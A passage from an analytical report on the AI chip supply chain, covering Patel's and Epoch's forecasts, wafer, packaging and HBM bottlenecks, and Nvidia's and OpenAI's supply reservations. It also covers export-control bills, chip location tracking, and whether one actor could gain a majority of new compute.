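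China's future share depends on its own factories. Patel says that in 2026 the country still relies heavily on smuggled chips, chips that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei, and memory from Samsung. He expects domestic production to add 5–10 gigawatts in 2028, and China's total to be 30 gigawatts or less that year. He calls an addition of 50 gigawatts in 2029 "completely reasonable", though some of that could be foreign chips. If most were domestic, he thinks the 50 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

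Epoch's forecast for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is much lower. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. In November 2026, Epoch also estimated that a large Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, since Patel's covers all Chinese chipmakers and assumes that domestic memory production expands. But they may be fairly close for 2028. After Patel's own discount for quality, 5–10 gigawatts of Chinese chips would be equivalent to 2–4 gigawatts of American ones, in a year when the world adds 70 gigawatts.

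Patel's figure of 50 gigawatts for China in 2029 is harder to accept. He expects the whole world to add 90–100 gigawatts that year, which would leave only 40–50 for everyone else, less than they would add in 2028. Either the world total is too low or the Chinese figure is too high. If both were right, China would add at least half of the world's new gigawatts but only about 30% of the world's new computing power after the discount for quality.

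## How do fabrication, packaging and memory limit who can get new chips?

To take half of the world's new compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would need chips that few companies can make. Much of those companies' output for the next year or two already has a buyer. The number of accelerators made each year, and who gets them, depends on the supply of advanced wafers, packaging and memory.

### From wafer to finished chip

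An accelerator is made on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, to which TSMC adds and removes material in thousands of steps. The critical step is lithography, in which a machine shines light through a stencil to print part of the circuit. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026. About 20 of those rounds use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines suitable for factory use.

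Testing and cutting the finished wafer takes one to four weeks and yields dozens of usable dies, each a single piece of silicon. Meanwhile, a memory maker such as SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron produces DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and stacks it to form HBM. TSMC then joins the dies and the HBM on a silicon base called an interposer. This packaging, with final assembly and testing, takes about eight weeks. If a package fails, the processor and memory inside it are scrapped too.

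In its AI Chip Components dataset, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold. A chip sold in mid-December would come from a wafer finished in early October and would have entered packaging late that month. An earlier Epoch AI study put fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment. By either estimate, a change in who gets wafers takes roughly a quarter to affect chip sales.

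### The binding input

A chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one sets the total. If L, H and P are the supplies of logic wafers, HBM and packaging, and l, h and q are the amounts each finished chip uses up, then

finished chips = the smallest of L/l, H/h and P/q.

The amount of each input needed per chip has to allow for failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wafer holds the dies for 30 chips, 70% of those work, and 95% of the working ones survive packaging. The wafer then yields about 20 finished chips, so each chip uses a twentieth of a wafer. If the world has enough logic dies for 12 million chips, packaging capacity for 10 million and HBM for 8 million, factories can finish only 8 million, and more packaging capacity would not increase output.

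The same rule applies to each actor separately. For example, an actor might have 60% of the world's packaging but only 30% of its HBM, in a year when the world has enough of each for 10 million chips and plenty of logic. The actor can package 6 million chips but has memory for only 3 million, so it makes 3 million. Everyone else has memory for 7 million but can package only 4 million, so they make 4 million. The actor therefore gets 43% of the 7 million chips made, leaving it with unused packaging for 3 million chips and everyone else with unused memory for 3 million.

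Both sides could gain by trading. The world would then make all 10 million chips, and the actor would get between 3 and 6 million of them, depending on how well it bargained. To get a majority, it would need more than 2 million of the 3 million extra chips. An actor that cared more about its share than its output would refuse any deal that gave it less than 4.3 million, because idle packaging also limits its rivals' output. So 60% of one scarce input could yield anywhere from 30% to 60% of new chips, and would guarantee 60% only if nothing else were scarce.

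The rule assumes that one input can't replace another. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether accelerators could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, since a wafer yields three to four times as many bits of it. Dylan Patel answered that the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. A stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through a centimetre or so of the chip's edge, while ordinary memory would move at most 0.13 terabytes a second through the same length. Slower chips might still suit AI work that nobody is waiting for, but he thinks customers with valuable tasks will pay for speed.

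### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI's component study estimated how much of the world's supply of logic wafers, packaging and HBM went into accelerators. It started from estimated sales of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon chips, added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and converted the total into components using each chip's size, memory and failure rates. To estimate the world supply of logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer and scaled up for TSMC's roughly 90% share of the market. For packaging, it used analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity, and for HBM, Micron's estimate that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025. Because most of these numbers are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with values drawn from a range for each.

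Epoch AI first reported that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The later dataset lowers these figures to 87% of packaging, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers combined. An accelerator maker that wanted more logic wafers could in principle outbid phone makers, but packaging and HBM had hardly any other buyers to outbid.

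That is an inference from who used the packaging and memory, not a direct measure of the shortage. The quarterly figures suggest that packaging ran short first, then HBM. The four designers used 98–99% of packaging around the turn of 2025, then 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC roughly doubled its capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly figures depend heavily on assumptions about timing, and some of the leftover packaging may have gone to designers outside the study. The annual figures are more reliable. For example, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 69%, close to the 68% that the market research firm TrendForce estimated.

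A company's share of a scarce input can change quickly. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 70% a year later, while its share of packaging rose from 53% to 59%. One reason for the HBM increase was that Nvidia's newer chips use more of it, with 288 gigabytes in the B300 compared with 80 in the H100. Another was that American export controls cut off Chinese buyers in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM just before the deadline, and Epoch AI estimates that buyers other than the four designers took 36% of supply that quarter and 15% in the next.

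### The shift to 3-nanometre wafers

The supply of logic wafers soon tightened. Nvidia, Google and Amazon had mostly used 4- and 5-nanometre processes, but their newest chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone and laptop chips were already using. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including those for the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. At 86%, there would be little capacity left for AI to take from other products.

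Phones were the largest remaining source of extra 3-nanometre wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPUs. Those chips would still need HBM, which is also in short supply. The researchers also estimated that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the wafers used for that DRAM would make only 20–27% more HBM. Memory makers also had less reason to switch to HBM, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable.

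TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) gives a similar account of the 3-nanometre squeeze. The SemiAnalysis analysts wrote in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but TrendForce expected only slight relief by 2027. Later reports fit TrendForce's forecast better. In July, TSMC's chief executive still called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all short in September.

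Packaging capacity might stay scarce without being the main limit, because TSMC makes most of the wafers and does most of the packaging. It has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot supply. If it keeps wafer and packaging capacity roughly balanced, a buyer needs matching shares of both, plus the HBM.

### The wafers behind a majority

According to Patel, one gigawatt of data centre capacity using Rubin chips requires about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The table scales these figures up to half of the additions he forecast on the August Dwarkesh Podcast. It is illustrative because it assumes that the buyer buys only Rubin chips.

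| Year | World additions | Half | 3-nm wafers | 5-nm wafers | DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 15 GW | 0.83 million | 90,000 | 2.6 million |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 25 GW | 1.4 million | 150,000 | 4.3 million |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 35 GW | 1.9 million | 210,000 | 6.0 million |

TSMC's target for 3-nanometre output is 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*. At that rate it would make about 2 million a year, and half of the 2027 additions would take 69% of them. AI's 86% share would be 1.7 million wafers, enough for 31 gigawatts of Rubin. The other 19 gigawatts that Patel expects in 2027 would have to come from new 3-nanometre capacity or from chips on other processes. (There is room for some of both. TSMC is building more 3-nanometre plants, and Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, uses a 4-nanometre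 process.)

DRAM looks easier to get. The 4.3 million wafers for half of 2027 come to about 350,000 a month, or 27% of Samsung and SK Hynix's combined capacity in early 2026. But phones, computers and ordinary servers were using most of that capacity.

A buyer that bought only Rubin chips could get half of new computing power with fewer wafers than the table shows, because newer chips do more work per watt.

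### How Nvidia reserved its supply

Nvidia has the largest known reservations for TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's output, followed by Broadcom and AMD. Analysts cited in Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* give Nvidia slightly fewer, 750,000 wafers, or 53.4% of about 1.4 million.

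Patel attributes this mostly to timing. Nvidia asked for capacity earlier than Google or Amazon and offered orders it could not cancel, perhaps with deposits. Google realized it needed more capacity late in 2025, after demand for its models jumped, and by his account TSMC replied that it could find perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. TrendForce also says Nvidia moved early, and that Google's delay left it short of other components. Patel says he pieced together the Google story from supply chain data, so its details are less certain than its outcome.

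For 2027, the same analysts expect AMD's packaging needs to grow from about 130,000 wafers to 530,000, and its share to rise from 9% to 20%. Nvidia's share would fall to 45.6%, although its needs would grow to 1.2 million wafers. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts the same shift. These are estimates of what the companies will need, which may differ from what TSMC has promised them.

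AMD's 20% share also overstates its position in AI accelerators. About 270,000 of its 530,000 wafers would go to Venice, a general-purpose server processor. Excluding Venice, AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 would be about 11% and Nvidia's about half. So whether Nvidia has a majority of packaging in 2027 depends on whether one counts Venice.

Nvidia's hold on wafers may be stronger. Dwarkesh Patel, citing SemiAnalysis's numbers from memory, said Nvidia would have around 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. That would be about four-fifths of the 3-nanometre capacity used for AI, though the figure includes Nvidia's processors and networking chips as well as its accelerators. If the packaging shortage eases and wafers remain scarce, the wafer figure will be a better guide to Nvidia's share of new accelerators.

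Allocations can also shift within a year. According to Chen's supply chain sources, by September 2026 TSMC had given Amazon's chip designers more 3-nanometre capacity because they were bringing out more AI chips. Nvidia sells nearly all the chips it makes, so its reservations mainly show which brand of chip the world will get. They may or may not also give Nvidia control over who uses those chips.

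### OpenAI's memory letters

A frontier lab can also try to reserve an input, such as memory, directly. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix, which planned to make more advanced memory chips, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* put that volume at around 40% of the world's DRAM output.

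By Patel's figures, 900,000 memory wafers a month would supply about 64 gigawatts of Rubin a year. He expects the world to add 90–100 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2029, the year in which a South Korean presidential adviser said OpenAI wanted the wafers. Taken at face value, OpenAI's request was for enough memory for roughly two-thirds of that new capacity. The fraction would be lower with later chips, which will need more memory per gigawatt than Rubin.

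The figure should be treated with caution. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out that the companies signed letters of intent, which obliged nobody to buy or deliver anything. The volume was also far more than the two makers could spare. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* estimates their capacity in February 2026 at about 680,000 and 620,000 wafers a month, so OpenAI's target was 69% of their combined capacity.

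A year later, little of this had turned into firm supply. Samsung was reportedly providing HBM for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026). But when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to Seoul on 31 October 2026, securing enough memory was among his challenges, according to Jie (2026) in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*. Neither company announced a new deal, and Samsung had already sold out of HBM for 2027, as TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported. Counting the letters as 40% of the world's memory would have badly overstated OpenAI's position. Nvidia, by contrast, could not cancel its orders.

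### Limits on building more

Fabrication, packaging and memory differ most in how long they take to expand. Packaging is the quickest. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for the equipment. A chip factory takes two to three years to build because its air must be almost free of particles, and Patel considers this clean space the main constraint in 2026 and 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building, so he does not expect their new factories to make much difference until late 2027 or 2028.

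While supply is fixed, a buyer can increase its share of production only by getting chips that would otherwise have gone to another buyer. This makes a sudden rise in share harder than it would be if factories could make more chips.

Patel expects ASML's lithography machines to be the limit by 2028 or 2029. He reasons that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, each of which passes through an EUV machine 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do nearly 600,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

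Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in early 2026. ASML can make about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all 700 were used for AI chips, the world could add 200 gigawatts of AI compute a year. Half of the AI compute added in 2028 would need about 120 machines, less than a third of those in place at the start of that year, so the supply of EUV machines would not yet stop one buyer from getting a majority. That supply would matter more as several buyers each tried to get 50 gigawatts or more a year, which is roughly what Sam Altman and Elon Musk have said they want.

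Dwarkesh Patel finds this hard to accept because he thinks someone would pay for more machines. He estimates that a $6 billion chip factory can produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt then earns about $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel agrees that the money will eventually have an effect, but thinks it will take years to move down the supply chain. Each machine needs about 18 near-perfect mirrors, most of them from the German firm Carl Zeiss, which has few people trained to make them. In early 2026 Zeiss did not plan to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, but by August it planned to. Dylan Patel thought a $10 billion offer could change its plans further, though he did not expect anyone to make one in the next three years.

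Older factories could partly ease the limit on chip production, because they can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. Each chip would do less work, and spreading a model over more chips wastes time on moving data between them. Patel still thinks the world might resort to these chips if compute becomes valuable enough. Forecasts of a fixed ceiling in AI have also tended to be wrong. Packaging and then electricity each looked like the limit for a while, but companies found ways to work around both.

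### How new suppliers weaken a reservation

A reservation covers only one supplier's output, so it is less valuable when customers can go elsewhere. Packaging is the clearest example. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that TSMC's capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that its partners could add 50,000 to 60,000. An actor that reserved 60% of TSMC's packaging capacity and none of its partners' would then hold only about 42% of the total.

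Chip designers have alternatives to TSMC's packaging. Intel has a rival method, EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, won large orders from American chip designers with a technique that costs about 30% less than TSMC's, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech*. But customers quickly reserved most of Powertech's capacity for the following year. Nvidia can also use the new suppliers, and has already turned to one of them, Amkor, to package chips meant for China.

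Advanced wafers are harder to get outside TSMC. Samsung and Intel trail TSMC at 3 nanometres, and companies settle most chip designs one to three years before production. A company that can't get enough capacity at TSMC therefore can't simply send the same design to another factory. Samsung has won orders from Tesla and Nvidia, and Anthropic is reportedly in early talks about using its 2-nanometre process. But Hsiao (2026) reports in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* that Samsung's own factories were nearly full by September.

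## Who controls new production: the maker, the designer, the buyer or the state?

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, so it would far exceed a warning threshold set at half of new production. But people don't generally worry that TSMC will overpower everyone else with AI workers, because it has no frontier model and no data centres full of accelerators. A threshold on new production has little meaning unless it specifies what the holder of the share can do with the chips.

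An actor might be able to keep new chips for its own use, deny them to someone else, or only charge more for them. Keeping them adds to its AI capability. Denying them can matter almost as much when chips are scarce, because the chips one buyer loses go to another. A supplier could in this way give a customer a majority of the chips without having a majority itself.

| Who | Keep new chips? | Deny them to others? | Raise the price? |
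|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Hardly | Yes | Yes, though TSMC does so slowly |
| Memory maker | No | Only if its rivals also refuse | Yes, quickly |
| Chip designer | If it also has data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Data centre owner | Yes, unless it has leased them out | Yes | Yes, if the chips are running and unleased |
| Lab that rents | Until the lease ends | By outbidding them | Its bids push prices up |
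| Government | Rarely | Yes, within its legal reach | Indirectly, by restricting supply |

### Foundries and memory makers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A single seller scores 10,000, and American agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each stage of AI production. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 (equivalent to 1.2 equal-sized firms) and HBM 4,174 (about 2.4 firms). Cloud computing scores 1,410 (about seven firms) and the use of frontier models about 1,150 (nearly nine firms).

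Akimitsu concludes that the debate about AI monopolies focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. This conclusion is right about who could stop production, but the index doesn't measure who could use the finished chips. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs. If it tried to keep the chips, it would need its own AI business to use them, and it would lose the customers whose designs it depends on.

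TSMC's power comes from its ability to withhold chips, and Akimitsu explains why this is a bigger threat than a price rise. A gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, which would cost $1.1 billion at an assumed $20,000 each, while the servers and networking for that gigawatt cost roughly $50 billion. Doubling the wafer price would raise the total by about 2%, but no chips could be made without the wafers. In practice, TSMC uses this power by deciding who gets the last few per cent of capacity. Refusing to supply anyone would cost TSMC revenue and leave its customers' shares of new chips much the same.

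Memory makers have used their position mainly to charge more. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they had raised prices very quickly and now capture far more of the value from AI than TSMC does. But there are three memory makers, so a buyer turned away by one can try the other two.

### What Nvidia can demand of its customers

Nvidia has started to influence what happens to its chips after it sells them. Its rules mainly affect neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates them chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment.

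Other reported conditions concern China. Nvidia has told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia therefore has some say over who rents its chips as well as who buys them.

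Nvidia would find it harder than Google to keep its chips for itself. It could build data centres, but it would then be competing with its largest customers, several of which design their own accelerators. Google designs TPUs, owns the data centres and runs a frontier lab, so it can keep as many TPUs as TSMC and the memory makers will supply. If each company had 30% of new production, that share would be a much better guide to how much AI Google could run than to how much Nvidia could.

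### How labs outbid other buyers

Frontier labs own few of the chips they use, so they get more compute mainly by outbidding other renters. On Patel's figures, a megawatt of compute costs $10–15 million a year and can earn a lab up to $50 million. Almost anyone can earn back that cost. Patel's example is a business that gets a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, downloads Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and sells its output online. Such a business would lose money if it paid much more than $15 million per megawatt, while a lab earning $50 million could pay two or even three times that and still make a profit.

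The profits then help pay for more chips. Suppose a lab pays $12.5 million a year for each megawatt and earns $50 million from each one that serves customers. Patel says labs have used about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. At that share, the lab earns an average of $20 million per megawatt across all its compute and has $7.5 million left after paying for it. If it spent all of that on more compute at the same price, its compute would grow by 60% a year.

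That is about as fast as Patel expects the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, to grow. A lab in this position could keep its share of the world's capacity but would need outside money to increase that share. The table shows how fast a lab could grow from its own revenue if it earned more or had to pay more for additional compute. It leaves out all costs except compute, and the lab still pays $12.5 million for the compute it already has.

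| Revenue per megawatt serving customers | New compute at $12.5 million | At $25 million | At $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 60% a year | 30% | 19% |
| $100 million | 220% a year | 110% | 69% |

Patel thinks the labs are on a path to earning $100 million per megawatt. At today's prices, a lab earning that much could more than triple its compute every year without investors. Even if new compute cost $40 million per megawatt, the lab's compute would grow slightly faster than the world total. Revenue from installed chips would then pay for a rising share of new ones, which is the strongest reason to expect a large share of installed chips to grow.

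The result depends on what Patel's $50 million covers. It seems to cover only the compute that serves customers, because in his example $10 spent on serving customers brings in $50. If it were an average over all of Anthropic's compute, Anthropic could already quadruple its compute each year from revenue alone. But Patel says the labs still take investors' money to grow faster, and that their cash flows can't yet pay for the industry's expansion. He expects the two labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, when AI capital spending will be about $2 trillion. The labs need less themselves because they mostly rent from data centre owners, who raise the capital.

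Labs may also choose to earn less now. Patel thinks they are already moving compute from customers to research, because they value a better model more than this year's profit. In the example above, a lab earning $50 million would only just cover its compute bill if it served customers with 25% of its compute. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that shareholders would accept the shift to research once the labs are public companies, since each gigawatt moved could cost $100 billion in sales.

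When a lab pays $40 million for a megawatt that used to cost $13 million, Nvidia and its memory suppliers have a reason to raise their prices. Patel expects such increases to spread slowly through the supply chain. They would slow the labs' growth, as the table shows, but the labs would still get the chips as long as they earned more from each one than anybody else.

### Owners who build before they have a customer

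A chip owner's bargaining power depends on when it finds a customer. Patel explains that most cloud companies need a customer before they can build. The customer signs a contract, the cloud company shows it to lenders, and the loan pays for the chips. By the time the chips are running, the customer has settled the price and has the right to use them.

SpaceX and Meta have large enough balance sheets to build a data centre without first signing a tenant. Once it is running, they can use it themselves or rent it to whoever needs compute most urgently. Patel says SpaceX rented capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt a year. At the top of that range, a gigawatt brings in $40 billion a year, about what its servers and networking cost, so SpaceX could recover its investment in roughly a year. Few other owners can build this way. Patel expects most compute to rent for less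 than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, because most of it will still need a tenant before construction starts.

He describes Meta as "effectively hoarding compute" and considers it and SpaceX the only plausible rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could build up compute for its own AI while renting some of it to the leaders, then take it back when the leases end. Lease length therefore matters when counting production shares by use. If Anthropic rents a tenth of the world's new compute from SpaceX for one year, SpaceX decides who uses those chips after that.

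### What governments can do

Governments mostly control new chips by denying them to others. When supply is short, refusing an export licence leaves more chips for buyers in other countries, though the government gets none itself. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

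The United States can also pressure foreign foundries because they depend on equipment that it can restrict. In 2020 it barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei on the grounds that TSMC's factories used American technology. The MATCH Act would extend this approach to chipmaking equipment by restricting sales to China of machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own export controls. An earlier version banned the servicing of restricted machines already in China, but the version Faisal describes would let ASML service them with American permission.

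Both bills, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, were close to passing in early December 2026. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to attach them to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

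Ownership stakes have given governments less power over chips than licences have. The US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel in August 2025, and a Taiwanese government fund holds about 6% of TSMC. Neither stake is big enough to let the government decide which customers get chips. Emergency powers could give governments more control. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States used the 1950 Defense Production Act to put its own orders for medical supplies ahead of other customers'. A government that did the same with AI chips could quickly take a large share of new production without owning a factory.

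A government can take control only of factories on its own soil, and most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan. Taiwan's government could seize them, but it would soon need Dutch machines, Korean memory and American chip designs. The United States has power over the designers and much of the equipment but can't order a factory in Taiwan to serve it first. Each of these governments could stop much of the production, but none could take over most of it without the others' cooperation.

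### Could one company own the whole chain?

A company that designed its own chips, made them, and ran them in its own data centres would need permission from far fewer people. It would also save money. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a supply chain of monopolies, each adding its own mark-up, produces less and charges more than a single integrated firm would.

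AI labs have taken first steps toward controlling their chip supply. OpenAI has designed a chip, and Anthropic is buying TPUs from Google and installing them with Fluidstack, a cloud company. For chips it designs itself, a lab doesn't depend on Nvidia's allocation or pay Nvidia's profit margin, but it still needs a foundry and a memory maker. Anthropic will own its TPUs, so they will be harder to take away, but it relies on Google to sell it more.

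Elon Musk's companies plan to go much further, with a chip factory in Texas called Terafab. Yu's *Inside Terafab* (2026) describes its purpose as securing compute for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. In August 2026, the Office of the Texas Governor confirmed a first phase worth more than $16.8 billion and a $30 million state grant in *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). The factory is to make logic chips and memory and package them under one roof, according to FOX 4's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* reports that construction began in April at a second site, on Tesla's Austin campus.

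The plan's scale and timing are less certain. The technology site devtake reports that a county filing from May put the first phase at $55 billion and the whole project at up to $119 billion. Either the first phase has shrunk since then or SpaceX now defines it differently. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips. SpaceX has some relevant experience in chip packaging, though making leading-edge logic is much harder. It was already expanding its own packaging plant at Bastrop in March 2025, and *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025) puts that investment at more than $280 million.

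Even if Terafab succeeds, $16.8 billion would buy less than 3 gigawatts of yearly output, and $119 billion about 20, at Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of $6 billion in factory investment per gigawatt. The full project would supply only about a fifth of what Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2029. It would need about 70 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, roughly as many as ASML makes in a year. Musk's companies would no longer depend on TSMC and Nvidia, but they would still depend on ASML and therefore on the governments that control its exports.

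### Can makers control chips they have already sold?

If a maker could switch off chips after selling them, a large share of past production would give it power over much of the installed stock. Nvidia says it has no such power and does not want it. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to trigger it could disable hospitals' scanners or air-traffic radar along with AI data centres. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with wiping a phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature. It accepts software that monitors and updates chips with the user's knowledge and consent.

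The security argument is a good one against a secret switch, or one that a single password could trigger worldwide, but it is weaker against checking where chips are, which Nvidia has become more willing to do. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software to verify chips' identity and location for American government audits. Nvidia says the software reports on chips and is not meant to disable them. The company will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

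EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* explains that the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Real networks are slower and less direct. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

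Few chips are under such checks so far. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start. Even if each of those GPUs had the computing power of two and a half H100s, their total would be less than half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken to China.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as inspections, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said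 "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

None of the three bills, as Faisal describes them, would require a remote off switch. A maker could stop providing software updates, but the chips would keep running the software they already had. But chipmaking machines need regular servicing, so ASML keeps more power over the machines it has sold than Nvidia does over the chips it has sold.

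Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that breaks its rules. This is a severe penalty when the world's stock of chips is growing fast. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and a cloud company with 10% of it gets no new chips, the company's share falls to less than 4% within a year, even though it keeps all the chips it already owns.

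## What can stop new chips from becoming working compute?

A buyer with a large share of new chips can gain a smaller share of working compute than its purchases suggest. By the conversion formula, Birch goes from 20% of the stock to a majority in 14 months if it receives 60% of new production. This assumes that Birch keeps getting 60%, switches its chips on as fast as its rivals do, and uses them itself. Real buyers often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

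### From sale to operation

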